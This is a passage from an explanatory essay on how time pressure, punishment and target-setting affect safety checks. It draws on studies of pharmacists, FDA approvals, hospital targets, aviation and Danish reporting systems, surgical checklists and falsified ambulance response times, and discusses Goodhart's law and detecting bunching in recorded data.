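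Experienced staff may also leave out checks when they have plenty of time. In *Protocols versus practice*, Elgebli, Hall and Phipps (2024) asked 12 community pharmacists in England to think aloud while checking three simulated prescriptions under quiet conditions, then compared their checks with a list of steps drawn from written pharmacy procedures. None mentioned allergies on the first two prescriptions, though nine did on the third. The third prescription was for a child, but only five pharmacists considered the patient's weight.

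Some pharmacists may have checked things without saying so, and 12 is a small sample. Still, senior pharmacists who discussed the results did not find them odd. They said experienced colleagues scan a prescription, judge which few steps matter and concentrate on those. They also expected the omissions to be worse in a busy shop. One manager said that with five baskets waiting and the phone ringing, a common painkiller prescription would go straight out. So time pressure probably adds to omissions that pharmacists already make by professional judgement, and extra time is unlikely to restore a step they consider pointless.

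### Drug approvals just before a deadline

A checker under a deadline may accept weaker evidence than usual, even with enough time to read everything. The best-known research on this concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which agreed to review deadlines in 1992 in return for fees from drug companies. Approvals then clustered in the weeks before the deadlines.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They initially reported that the drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Safety withdrawals are rare, so this estimate rested on few cases and had a very wide margin of error. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team published a correction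 but stood by its conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

A drug with troubling trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline undecided, and it may also be more dangerous however carefully the FDA reviews it. Comparing drugs by approval date therefore does not separate the effect of hurried approval from the risks of the drugs themselves.

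In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li partly avoid this difficulty by studying informal deadlines. They found that drug approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. An approaching holiday does not make a drug harder to review, so difficult cases alone are a less convincing explanation here. But officials may still choose which files to clear before the holiday, and those drugs may differ from the rest.

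Neither line of research can show what happened during the review. An official who approves a drug on the last working day of December may have accepted more uncertainty about the drug or may have read less of the file. The evidence that time pressure lowers standards is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes drivers speed or examiners search less.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

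Time pressure can also make people safer. In the early 2000s, the English health service told hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Departures soon clustered just before the four-hour mark.

Some hospitals gamed their waiting times. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes hospitals that left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them in time. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Helene Donnelly, a nurse at Stafford Hospital, told a public inquiry that senior colleagues had instructed staff to falsify waiting times.

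Yet Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that the target also saved lives. They used the bunching to work out how long patients would have waited without the target. They estimated that affected patients waited about 20 minutes less and that their mortality fell by about 14%. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment in the emergency department and admitted more patients to wards, so they were not simply rushing.

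Admitting a patient stops the four-hour clock, so some of the extra admissions may have been gaming too. The researchers concluded from which patients benefited and how crowded their hospitals were that shorter waits were the more likely cause of the fall in deaths. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, and the mortality figure relies on their estimate of what would have happened without the target. But hospitals cannot falsify a patient's survival as they can a departure time, so gaming the clock cannot account for the whole result.

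The target seems to have worked because time in a waiting room does nothing for a sick person, so hospitals could cut some of it without shortening examinations or tests. On most days, the mechanic who goes from 60 minutes to 55 can similarly save the five minutes without taking them from the checks.

### Surgeons who wanted to save time

People can also keep doing a check under time pressure if they believe it saves time. In *Time pressure in surgical teams*, van Harten, Niessen and colleagues (2025) followed a team of about 45 people in a Dutch academic hospital as it introduced a daily briefing on the day's patients, risks and equipment. The lead researcher observed the team for 103 hours over ten months.

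The team admired speed, and most of the pressure to work quickly came from its own members. The department's manager would have preferred fewer operations, because the hospital was not paid for the extra ones. Many surgeons nevertheless accepted the briefing, largely because nurses told them it revealed missing equipment early and so saved time later in the day. One surgeon, whom his colleagues knew as very fast, already had his own version. He phoned the nurses the day before each operation to tell them what he needed, and kept everyone informed as he worked.

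When time was short, surgeons often compromised the new briefing, for example by staying away until a junior doctor had made the first incision. But the team always carried out the older pause before incision, even though one surgeon privately doubted that it made patients safer. The researchers conclude that people keep up habits under time pressure because they no longer consider whether to perform them.

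The study followed a single team that did mostly planned operations, and the lead researcher also trained its members and ran their meetings. It did not measure lost minutes or harm to patients. A team can also perform a routine badly, and surgical teams elsewhere have ticked off checklist items they did not do. Still, the case shows that a team can respond to the same pressure by protecting one check and neglecting another.

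Time pressure is most likely to remove slack rather than checks when there is idle time to cut or when the check prevents delays later in the day. The person who spends time on the check also has to benefit from it. A surgeon who spends time on a briefing at eight in the morning may get some of it back by the afternoon. A food inspector who stays late to examine one more freezer gets nothing back, because any illness she prevents would have happened to a stranger weeks later.

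### How margins shrink over quiet years

An organisation usually loses its time margin gradually. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this process as a drift. He pictured an organisation working within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or has an accident. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers try to avoid overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both responses move the organisation closer to the accident boundary.

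People notice when they approach the first two boundaries, because losses appear in the accounts and overwork is exhausting. They usually cannot see the third. Rasmussen argued that several layers of protection make it even harder to see. If one layer stops working, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody gets a warning. One more ordinary lapse is then enough to cause an accident, and the person who commits it may look like the sole cause.

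The mechanic's job gives a rough numerical example of this drift. Suppose her workshop does 1,000 jobs a year and at first allows 62 minutes for each, so that no job overruns. After each year without an accident, the manager cuts the allowance by one minute. Staff skip a check whenever a job overruns, and each skipped check carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident.

| Year of cuts | Time allowed | Jobs with a skipped check | Chance of an accident that year | Chance of no accident so far |
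|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 minutes | 50 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 57 minutes | 250 | 2.5% | 93% |
| 10 | 52 minutes | 500 | 5% | 76% |

By the tenth year, staff skip a check on half of all jobs, and the yearly risk is ten times what it was after the first cut. Yet the chance that nothing has gone wrong is still about three in four, and the manager would then have ten good years that seem to show the cuts were safe. No single cut was reckless. Each saved a minute and raised the yearly risk by half a percentage point, an increase nobody could have detected from the accident record.

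Rasmussen's account is a way of interpreting accidents and is hard to test, because almost any accident can look like the end of a drift once investigators know where to look. It does give a practical reason to count skipped checks, since the workshop would have 50 to examine in the first year, long before its first likely accident. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to cope near it rather than run campaigns urging everyone to be careful, because the pressures towards the boundary return when a campaign ends.

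### Setting time aside for checks

The obvious remedy is to give people enough time and protect it. In the Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, Frakes and Wasserman propose giving patent examiners more time, limiting repeat applications, and changing the office's finances. They predict that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. It would also roughly double the examining work for the same number of applications. They base the prediction mostly on what happened when examiners lost time, so they assume that examiners would use regained hours as they used the original ones.

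Ibanez and Toffel suggest limiting or evening out the number of inspections each inspector does in a day, often at no extra cost. A department could also start long inspections early enough to finish before the end of the shift. The benefit would be small but still worth the schedule change. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that removing the shift-end effect entirely would raise the number of violations cited by only 1.4%.

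Time for a check also has to be available at the right moment. In *Compliance and initiative*, Costa, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied a Brazilian unit that makes radioactive medicines for cancer patients. Its procedure required a second person to check the assembly of the equipment, a rule the workers had recommended. But when the first operator needed the check, the second was busy with his own part of the process and doubted that the check was useful. An internal audit attributed the omission to staff working on autopilot. The two operators needed a few free minutes at the same time, which a longer shift would not have given them. The first operator instead checked his own connections repeatedly, which is sensible but loses the benefit of having another person check them.

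Setting time aside for checks or rest can also increase the pressure on the remaining work time. If the mechanic's manager protects her 12 minutes of checks but allows only 48 minutes for the whole job, she has 36 minutes for 40 minutes of work and has to hurry. Similarly, limits on hours protect the truck drivers' rest, but when electronic logs made those limits harder to evade, drivers sped up during the hours they had left. Scott and colleagues suggest further study of more flexible hours rules, so that small carriers do not lose so much of their working day waiting at loading docks. Nobody knows yet whether such rules would reduce speeding, but protected time has to come with a longer total allowance, less work or less waiting.

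None of these studies gave one group of workers protected time for checks and compared them with a group that had none. The case for protecting time rests mainly on what happens when people lose it. The pharmacists' results also show that some checks stay undone even in a quiet room.

An allowance also helps only if later cost cutting leaves it in place. On 65% of her jobs, the mechanic does not need the last 5 of her 60 minutes, so anyone looking for savings will see those minutes as waste. Removing them would raise the share of jobs that overrun from 10% to 35%.

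## How punishing errors changes what gets reported

A mechanic who runs out of time and skips a check has to decide whether to tell anyone. If her employer punishes errors, she has a reason to take more care next time, but also a reason to keep quiet about the check she skipped. Both responses lower the number of reported errors, but only taking more care improves safety.

Suppose a hospital's staff make 100 medication errors a year and report 60% of them. Managers then start disciplining people for errors, and staff respond in both ways.

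| Invented case | Before punishment | After punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Share reported | 60% | 30% | Halved |
| Errors on record | 60 | 27 | −55% |
| Errors nobody reported | 40 | 63 | +58% |

Managers who saw only the recorded errors would think the policy had cut errors by more than half, when it had prevented one in ten. The drop in reporting alone would have cut recorded errors from 60 to 30. The hospital also can't learn from the 63 errors a year that now go unreported, up from 40, and it may miss the chance to treat some of the patients affected.

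Punishment does little to stop people forgetting a check, but it gives them a reason to hide the mistake. Punishing honest slips is therefore likely to prevent many reports while making people only slightly more careful.

### Hospital units with better leaders and more recorded errors

An evening nurse found that a heart surgery patient was receiving lidocaine, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, instead of heparin, which prevents clots. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six health professionals had shared responsibility for the case. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, used this example to argue that failing to notice an error matters as much as making it. She asked whether some groups of staff caught errors better than others, and expected well-led groups to have fewer errors.

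She studied eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reviewing patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed patients or could have, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per thousand patient-days, depending on the unit. Of the 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists surveyed about their unit, 159 responded. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey answers, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes.

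The better-led units had more recorded errors. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its rating for the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Allowing for the severity of patients' illness made the relationship slightly stronger, so it was not explained by the better-led units having sicker patients.

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. The units' ranking by openness closely matched their error rates, with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine quotes another nurse who was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad". Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors also found in the charts. If the better-led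 units had made more errors, the charts should have shown it too.

The study covered only eight units, though, so each of these results is fragile. The difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance, and the correlation between error rates and the survey's direct measure of willingness to report was only 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Better-led units may also have noticed more of their errors, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that someone detected. Her study is a good reason to distrust a low error count, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many errors staff hide out of fear.

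### Bonuses for injury-free periods

A bonus for going a month or a year without injuries has much the same effect as a fine for reporting one. Suppose 20 workers will each get $100 if nobody on the team reports an injury this year. A worker who cuts his hand in December can report it and lose $100, or bandage it himself and say nothing. Reporting it would also cost his colleagues $1,900 between them, so they have a reason to want him to stay quiet.

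The BP refinery in Texas City tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates before an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180 others in March 2005. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used the case to introduce its review of such bonuses. Fear of reprisals alone could have stopped workers from reporting risks, so the case doesn't show that the bonuses did.

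The wider evidence is also thin. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) identified six studies of safety incentive programmes, of which two examined injury reporting. Neither found an effect, but both relied on workers' perceptions (one asked nurses how often people in their workplace reported injuries), so they cannot rule one out. GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, and several thought that injury-free bonuses discouraged reporting, particularly when the reward was large and the injury minor or easy to hide. Some said this is hard to test because researchers can't see workers' medical records, and so can't identify people who were hurt but didn't report it.

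Drug tests after accidents also make reporting an injury riskier for workers, and the evidence about them is somewhat better. Morantz and Mas found in *Does Post-Accident Drug Testing Reduce Injuries?* that injury claims at a large retail chain fell significantly in the districts that introduced testing. They also found circumstantial evidence that part of the fall came from workers reporting fewer of their injuries. An earlier GAO survey, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Post-Accident Drug Testing As A Disincentive to Accident Reporting*, found that 67% of occupational health practitioners had seen workers fear discipline for reporting an injury or illness.

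Employers may also want a low injury count for other reasons, such as winning contracts. GAO estimated that 22% of US manufacturers had injury-rate bonuses in 2010. Among manufacturers doing contract work, the figure was 38% for those whose prospective customers had asked about their injury rates and 13% for the rest. Firm size may explain part of this gap, because larger firms are more likely to have such programmes and may also get more of these requests. Still, a manufacturer that needs a low injury rate to win a contract has little incentive to care whether its bonus discourages workers from reporting injuries.

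### What US rules allow

Before GAO's review, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, barred employers with injury-rate bonuses from one of its recognition programmes, which exempts workplaces with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. In 2013, after the review, OSHA applied the same policy to a similar programme for small employers, according to GAO. Since 2016, OSHA has become more permissive about these bonuses.

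In 2016 OSHA issued a rule against retaliation for reporting injuries. OSHA considered a reporting procedure unreasonable if it would discourage a reasonable employee from accurately reporting an injury. In guidance that year, OSHA said that withholding a bonus because of a reported injury could be retaliation.

The agency withdrew that guidance two years later. In *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, Stille (2018) told inspectors that employers could offer bonuses for low injury rates, and withhold one because of a reported injury, if they took adequate precautions to make employees feel free to report. If the bonus was substantial, a promise not to retaliate might not be enough. Stille suggested that employers also reward workers for identifying hazards, train them in their reporting rights and measure their willingness to report. An article in the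 trade magazine ISHN described the change as a return to blaming the worker.

The 2016 rule still bans retaliation and requires a reasonable reporting procedure, according to *Employee involvement* in the eCFR, an online copy of federal regulations current to 6 August 2026. Since 2018, OSHA has read the rule as allowing injury-free bonuses unless the employer runs them in a way that discourages reporting. It is hard for an inspector to show that a bonus discourages reporting, because the injuries that would be evidence of it were never reported.

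Paying people to report hazards is a safer design. Some workers may file trivial reports for the money, but managers can read and discard those.

### A driver who didn't use the emergency brake

Punishment can also deter people from acting to make an error less dangerous. On 2 May 2009, a driver for East Japan Railway (JR East) had only 15 minutes to turn around an extra holiday train at Hirosaki Station in northern Japan. While he was out of the cab unlocking a door for the conductor, the train rolled 30 centimetres. He stopped it and moved it back, but did not report the movement to the dispatcher.

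The driver left on time and went through a set of points, where trains move between tracks, at 56 km/h, though the limit was 25. Izumi recounts in *Placing Blame on the Driver Alone* that he felt a strong jolt and applied the ordinary service brake, then did so again after a second jolt. The train ran on for a kilometre before stopping, but it did not derail and nobody was hurt.

According to Izumi, JR East concluded that the driver should have used the emergency brake at the first jolt, and that he had been worried about being sent for re-education. An emergency stop would presumably have been harder to hide than a gentle one. If so, braking hard would have amounted to reporting himself, and the penalty for the error discouraged him from limiting its consequences.

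Managers also wrote drivers' mistakes on a whiteboard near the roll-call area, and drivers hoped colleagues would make new mistakes so that their own would come off the board. After two months of retraining and monitoring, the company told the driver he was no longer qualified to drive. He spent a year in an office and then moved to station duties.

Izumi was a drivers' union official arguing against this decision, so he had reason to stress the role of fear. Surprise may also explain the driver's choice of brake, because he had expected the service brake to stop the train. JR East could fairly reply that it had a duty to passengers to remove a driver who might do the same again. But it fitted the points with equipment to stop a speeding train only after the incident. This equipment protects passengers from every driver who misses the limit, including those who would never admit to it.

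### Inspections that made workplaces safer

The best evidence that sanctions can still improve safety comes from California, where the state's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced the firms' employment or sales.

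The 9.4% drop is in workers' compensation claims, so some of it could in principle be injuries that workers stopped reporting. However, people mostly hide minor injuries, which would reduce the number of claims more than their cost. Here the cost fell more, by 26%. That figure is a rough estimate because injury costs vary a great deal, but the pattern suggests that workplaces did become safer.

The California inspections differed from the Hirosaki driver's punishment in two ways that probably matter. Inspectors penalised employers for hazards they found themselves, so no worker had to confess. The inspections were also random, so an employer could not avoid one by hiding injuries. Hiding injuries might work if the regulator chose workplaces by their injury counts, as OSHA does for some inspections.

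The study can't separate the effect of penalties from the effect of an expert visiting and pointing out hazards. It supports inspections backed by sanctions but doesn't show how large the sanctions need to be.

### A lower sanction for people who report themselves

An employer may be able to keep most of the deterrent effect of punishment and still get people to report errors. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) explains how. Someone who breaks a rule and says nothing faces an expected sanction of q × S, where q is the chance of being caught and S is the penalty. The authority can offer anyone who confesses a guaranteed sanction just below that amount.

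In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a 200-unit sanction gave an expected sanction of 10 units. If the sanction for confessing is 9 units, a rule-breaker is better off confessing. She still faces almost the same sanction as before, so the deterrent is nearly unchanged. The authority no longer has to search for people who come forward, and it can repair the damage sooner.

When detection is rare, an employer must reduce the sanction sharply for people who confess. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the sanction for confessing must be less than a twentieth of the full sanction. An employer that reduces it by only a third will get few confessions, and may wrongly conclude that its staff are dishonest.

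Confessing can also hurt a driver beyond the penalty the employer sets. If he would give up 15 units to keep his name off the whiteboard and expects to lose only 10 by staying silent, he is better off staying silent even if the official penalty for reporting is zero. To get him to report, the employer would have to get rid of the whiteboard, keep reports confidential or catch more of the people who stay silent.

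Kaplow and Shavell wrote about people who can choose whether to break a rule. The argument for leniency is stronger for honest errors, because an employer loses little deterrence by not punishing them. AI developers have tried a related approach, rewarding models in training for admitting faults.

### Non-punitive reporting in American aviation

Under non-punitive reporting, people who report an honest error are not punished for it. The best-known example grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided crashing because of the same misunderstanding. They reported it within their company, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

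The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend their licences, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that disciplines them. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database.

A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspension for a violation, but only if all of these conditions hold:

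- The violation was inadvertent, not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot to have committed another violation in the previous five years.

The report removes only the penalty, so the FAA can still investigate the event using other evidence and record a violation. This protection might cover a pilot who forgot the flight-control check before takeoff, but it would not cover one who deliberately skipped it.

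Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early years to more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. Over that time, flying also grew, and airlines started sending in reports from their own programmes. A report can also protect a pilot from suspension if the FAA learns of a violation some other way, so some pilots report minor events mainly to protect themselves. Analysts then have to find the important warnings among these reports.

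### Denmark's protection for health workers

Denmark's Act on Patient Safety took effect in January 2004. It required hospital staff to report adverse events, meaning events in treatment that harmed a patient or could have. The Act bars employers, health regulators and courts from punishing health workers because of their reports.

The Danish protection covers only the report. If a patient complains about the same error, the authorities can still investigate it and discipline the person responsible, using the patient's records and other evidence. Reporting therefore adds no legal risk for a Danish nurse, but it doesn't reduce the risk she already faces, as it does for an American pilot. This gives her less reason than the pilot to file reports just to protect herself, but also less reason to report at all, which may be why Danish law makes reporting a duty.

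Danish hospitals submitted nearly 6,000 reports in the national system's first year, and a decade later the system received well over 100,000 a year. Much of that growth came from extending the system to general practice, pharmacies and municipal care in 2010, and to patients and their relatives in 2011.

An earlier Danish law, which protected air traffic controllers, allows a clearer before-and-after comparison. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50 a year. The number of such incidents is very unlikely to have tripled in a year, so most of the increase must have come from events that controllers would previously have kept to themselves.

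### What a rise in reports can mean

A large increase in reports does not prove that a non-punitive rule has made people safer. If the hospital in the first example stopped punishing errors, the number of recorded errors could rise from 27 to 56 even if people were no safer.

| Invented case | Errors made | Share reported | Errors on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under punishment | 90 | 30% | 27 |
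| Afterwards, if staff learn from reports | 80 | 70% | 56 |
| Afterwards, if staff become careless | 112 | 50% | 56 |

Errors have fallen by 11% in one case and risen by 24% in the other, but the record is the same in both. Supporters of the new rule would assume that errors fell (the middle row), while anyone who thinks it has made staff careless would assume that they rose (the bottom row). NASA warns users of its aviation database that voluntary reports cannot show how often an event happens.

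More reports are still useful because each one describes a problem that somebody can fix. The Virginia crash might not have happened if one report had reached the right people. But reports prevent accidents only if someone reads them and changes something.

To find out which row it is in, the hospital needs a count that doesn't depend on staff being willing to report errors. Reviewers could check the same number of randomly chosen patient charts each year, using the same method. They would miss errors that weren't recorded in the charts, but fear of punishment would affect their count much less than it affects reports. The reviews would also take many hours of skilled work, which may be why managers often rely on the number of reports instead.

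## How a check is recorded as passed without doing its job

Most managers rarely watch safety inspections and instead see a tick, a time or a reading that someone else recorded. Even a hospital that reviews random patient charts, and so no longer depends on staff to report their errors, still depends on what staff wrote in the charts. If the person recording a check needs a good result, the record can show a pass when nobody looked for the hazard. A false pass can do more harm than a blank box, because a surgeon who sees the blank might still ask the skipped question herself.

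### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a railway's records show fewer brake failures at depots that logged more brake inspections. If the railway starts rewarding depots for logged inspections, they will log more of them, and the log will no longer show which depots have sound brakes.

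Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. For example, the depots might take mechanics off repairs to fill in the log, which would make the brakes worse as well as the data.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and its goal.

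Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A score reflects true quality plus some luck, so picking the highest scores also favours the lucky. Suppose an airline chooses the best of 50 repair shops by inspection score, and luck varies between shops as much as quality does. If the average score is 70 and the winner scored 90, the winner's true quality is probably nearer 80, which still makes it a better choice than an average shop. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest variant to beat, because evaluators can adjust high scores towards the average.

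Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship holds for ordinary values but not for extreme ones. Among mechanics who take 20 to 30 minutes to inspect a set of brakes, the faster ones may find more faults because they have more experience. An employer who takes speed as a sign of skill and hires a mechanic who finishes in five minutes will probably get someone who skips most of the inspection.

Causal Goodhart happens when managers change the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Well-run wards tend to have complete safety forms, so a hospital might hire clerks to chase up the missing ones. Every ward would then have complete forms, whether or not it was well run.

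Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. For example, a garage that wants repeat customers may pass a car with worn tyres. A reward can also create the problem it is meant to reduce. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. OSHA's suggested bonuses for spotting hazards carry a small risk of this, since a worker could create a hazard to report it.

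Stricter discipline might deter the garage, but it would do nothing about the repair shops' lucky scores or the clerks' forms, because everyone in those cases was honest.

### Ticked boxes in the operating theatre

The simplest way to falsify a check is to tick the box without doing the check. This is easy with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist because most of its 19 items consist of people telling each other things, which leaves no record except the tick. The items take about three minutes in total and are done before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the theatre.

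*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy et al., 2012) reports observations of 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision checklist every time. The teams performed an average of 4 of its 13 items, and no team performed all of them.

Records from a hospital in Tunisia show much worse compliance, but may be more accurate. *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* (Aouicha, Tlili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 760 randomly selected operations over 19 months, as the hospital introduced the checklist with extra support and then withdrew that support. Only 39.7% of the files contained a checklist. The monthly share peaked at 60% and averaged 29.4% in the last four months.

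| Operations | Files containing a checklist |
|---|---|
| Planned | 48.1% |
| Emergency | 10.1% |
| Day shift | 47.0% |
| Night shift | 9.0% |

Staff had ticked every item on 64.9% of the checklists in the files. The researchers did not watch the operations, so they could not tell how many of the ticked checks had been done. They also interviewed 13 theatre nurses, one of whom said, "Sometimes we just tick the boxes quickly because the surgeon is impatient." The nurses mentioned time pressure more often than any other barrier, especially in emergencies, and all of them said it was difficult to insist on the checklist against a surgeon's authority.

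Another nurse recalled a colleague asking a patient about allergies, as the checklist requires. The patient described a severe reaction to penicillin, which staff were about to give. The file did not mention the reaction. If the colleague had ticked the item without asking, the form would have looked the same.

A nurse manager complained that nobody checked whether staff used the list. The lack of checking is probably why so many forms were missing or incomplete, but it also gave staff little reason to fake them. If the hospital started punishing staff for blank boxes, they would tick more boxes, but the forms wouldn't show whether nurses were asking more questions.

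Some American hospitals have gone further and made it impossible to leave the boxes blank. *Using i-PARIHS to assess implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (Elam, Louis and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 51 clinicians and administrators in five rich countries. A US nurse described software that would not let her close a patient's record until she had entered the pre-incision check. This only ensures that everybody enters the check, although she thought it ensured that everybody did it. A surgeon in New Zealand preferred a list on the wall because people stopped and listened. That may well be the better check, but it leaves no record of individual items, so his managers would have to rely on his account.

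Staff can also do the work without completing the record. For *The introduction of a safety checklist in two UK hospital emergency departments*, Stone, Banks and colleagues (2020) spent 66 hours observing staff and interviewed 26 of them. The checklist was meant to make sure that staff regularly measured patients' vital signs. When the departments were busy, staff prioritized taking the measurements and wrote them on the usual chart, but often didn't fill in the checklist. Managers had promoted it partly as evidence for lawsuits and inspectors, so many staff saw it as paperwork. Anyone who judged these departments by their checklists would have concluded that staff were neglecting patients they had examined.

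### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

Response times seem harder to fake than ticks on a checklist, because a clock measures them. Around 2000, the English health service told ambulance services to arrive within eight minutes for 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. From 2002 it gave each service a public rating of zero to three stars, and chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs.

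*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that recorded performance improved quickly, but only where it counted toward the ratings.

| English services reaching 75% of calls within eight minutes | 2000–01 | 2002–03 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls (a key target) | 3 of 32 | 17 of 31 | 26 of 31 |
| Other emergency calls (no eight-minute target) | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 | 1 of 31 |

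Some of the improvement came from choosing which calls to count. Each service decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that controllers put a call in the top category only if an ambulance could get there in time, or changed its category afterwards. Inspectors found hard evidence of this at only one service. But controllers can select the easy cases just by being generous in their judgements, which leaves little evidence.

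Services could also make response times look shorter by changing how they measured them. In 2006, after whistle-blowers came forward, an audit found that 6 of the 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. Some did not start timing as soon as they received the call. Others had not synchronised the switchboard's clocks with the paramedics' clocks.

The crudest method was to alter the recorded response time afterwards. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" times. In Wiltshire, control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectors had named Wiltshire among the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the service had changed its leadership at least twice since. New leaders apparently did not help much while managers' jobs still depended on response times that staff could edit.

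Even an accurately recorded response time would have been only a proxy for saving lives. The case for the target rested partly on a study of Scottish patients whose hearts had stopped. Of those seen by ambulance crews within 14 minutes, 6% survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that this would rise to between 8% and 10% if crews arrived in eight or five minutes. The target had a sharp cutoff at eight minutes, although survival does not suddenly drop at that point. Inspectors reported a common view among staff that arriving in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if the crew saved the patient.

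### What bunching can reveal

The inspectors found the altered times by plotting how many calls each service had recorded at each response time. The counts should fall fairly smoothly after the peak, because neither traffic nor distance changes at exactly eight minutes. An excess of results just on the passing side of a threshold is called bunching. In this invented example, staff have changed the recorded times of 60 late calls.

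| Recorded response time | Calls, true times | Calls, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 6:01 to 7:00 | 120 | 120 |
| 7:01 to 8:00 | 110 | 170 |
| 8:01 to 9:00 | 100 | 40 |
| 9:01 to 10:00 | 90 | 90 |

The rewritten record has too many calls just under eight minutes and too few just over. To test for this, inspectors fitted a trend to the calls in the minute before the threshold, used it to predict the number in the next minute, and compared the prediction with the record.

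Bunching can have an innocent cause. One service had a spike at eight minutes, but it also had spikes at all the other whole minutes, because staff had rounded many of the times to the nearest minute. Even this rounding can raise a service's pass rate. If exactly eight minutes counts as a pass, rounding turns a response of 8 minutes 20 seconds into a pass and never turns a pass into a failure.

People can also game a threshold without falsifying anything, by hurrying only when they are close to missing it. The US government ranks airlines by the share of their flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late. An airline can improve its ranking by giving a gate to a flight that is about to be 16 minutes late ahead of one that is already an hour late, though its passengers as a group may wait longer. *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe,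 2015) found that airlines responded differently to the 15-minute threshold, and related the differences to how the airlines were run, including whether employees earned bonuses for a good ranking.

The pattern in the data can't always show whether a record is false or reflects a real last-minute effort, as with the English hospitals whose patients left just before the four-hour mark. To find out, someone has to measure the same thing again independently.

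### An experiment with pollution auditors

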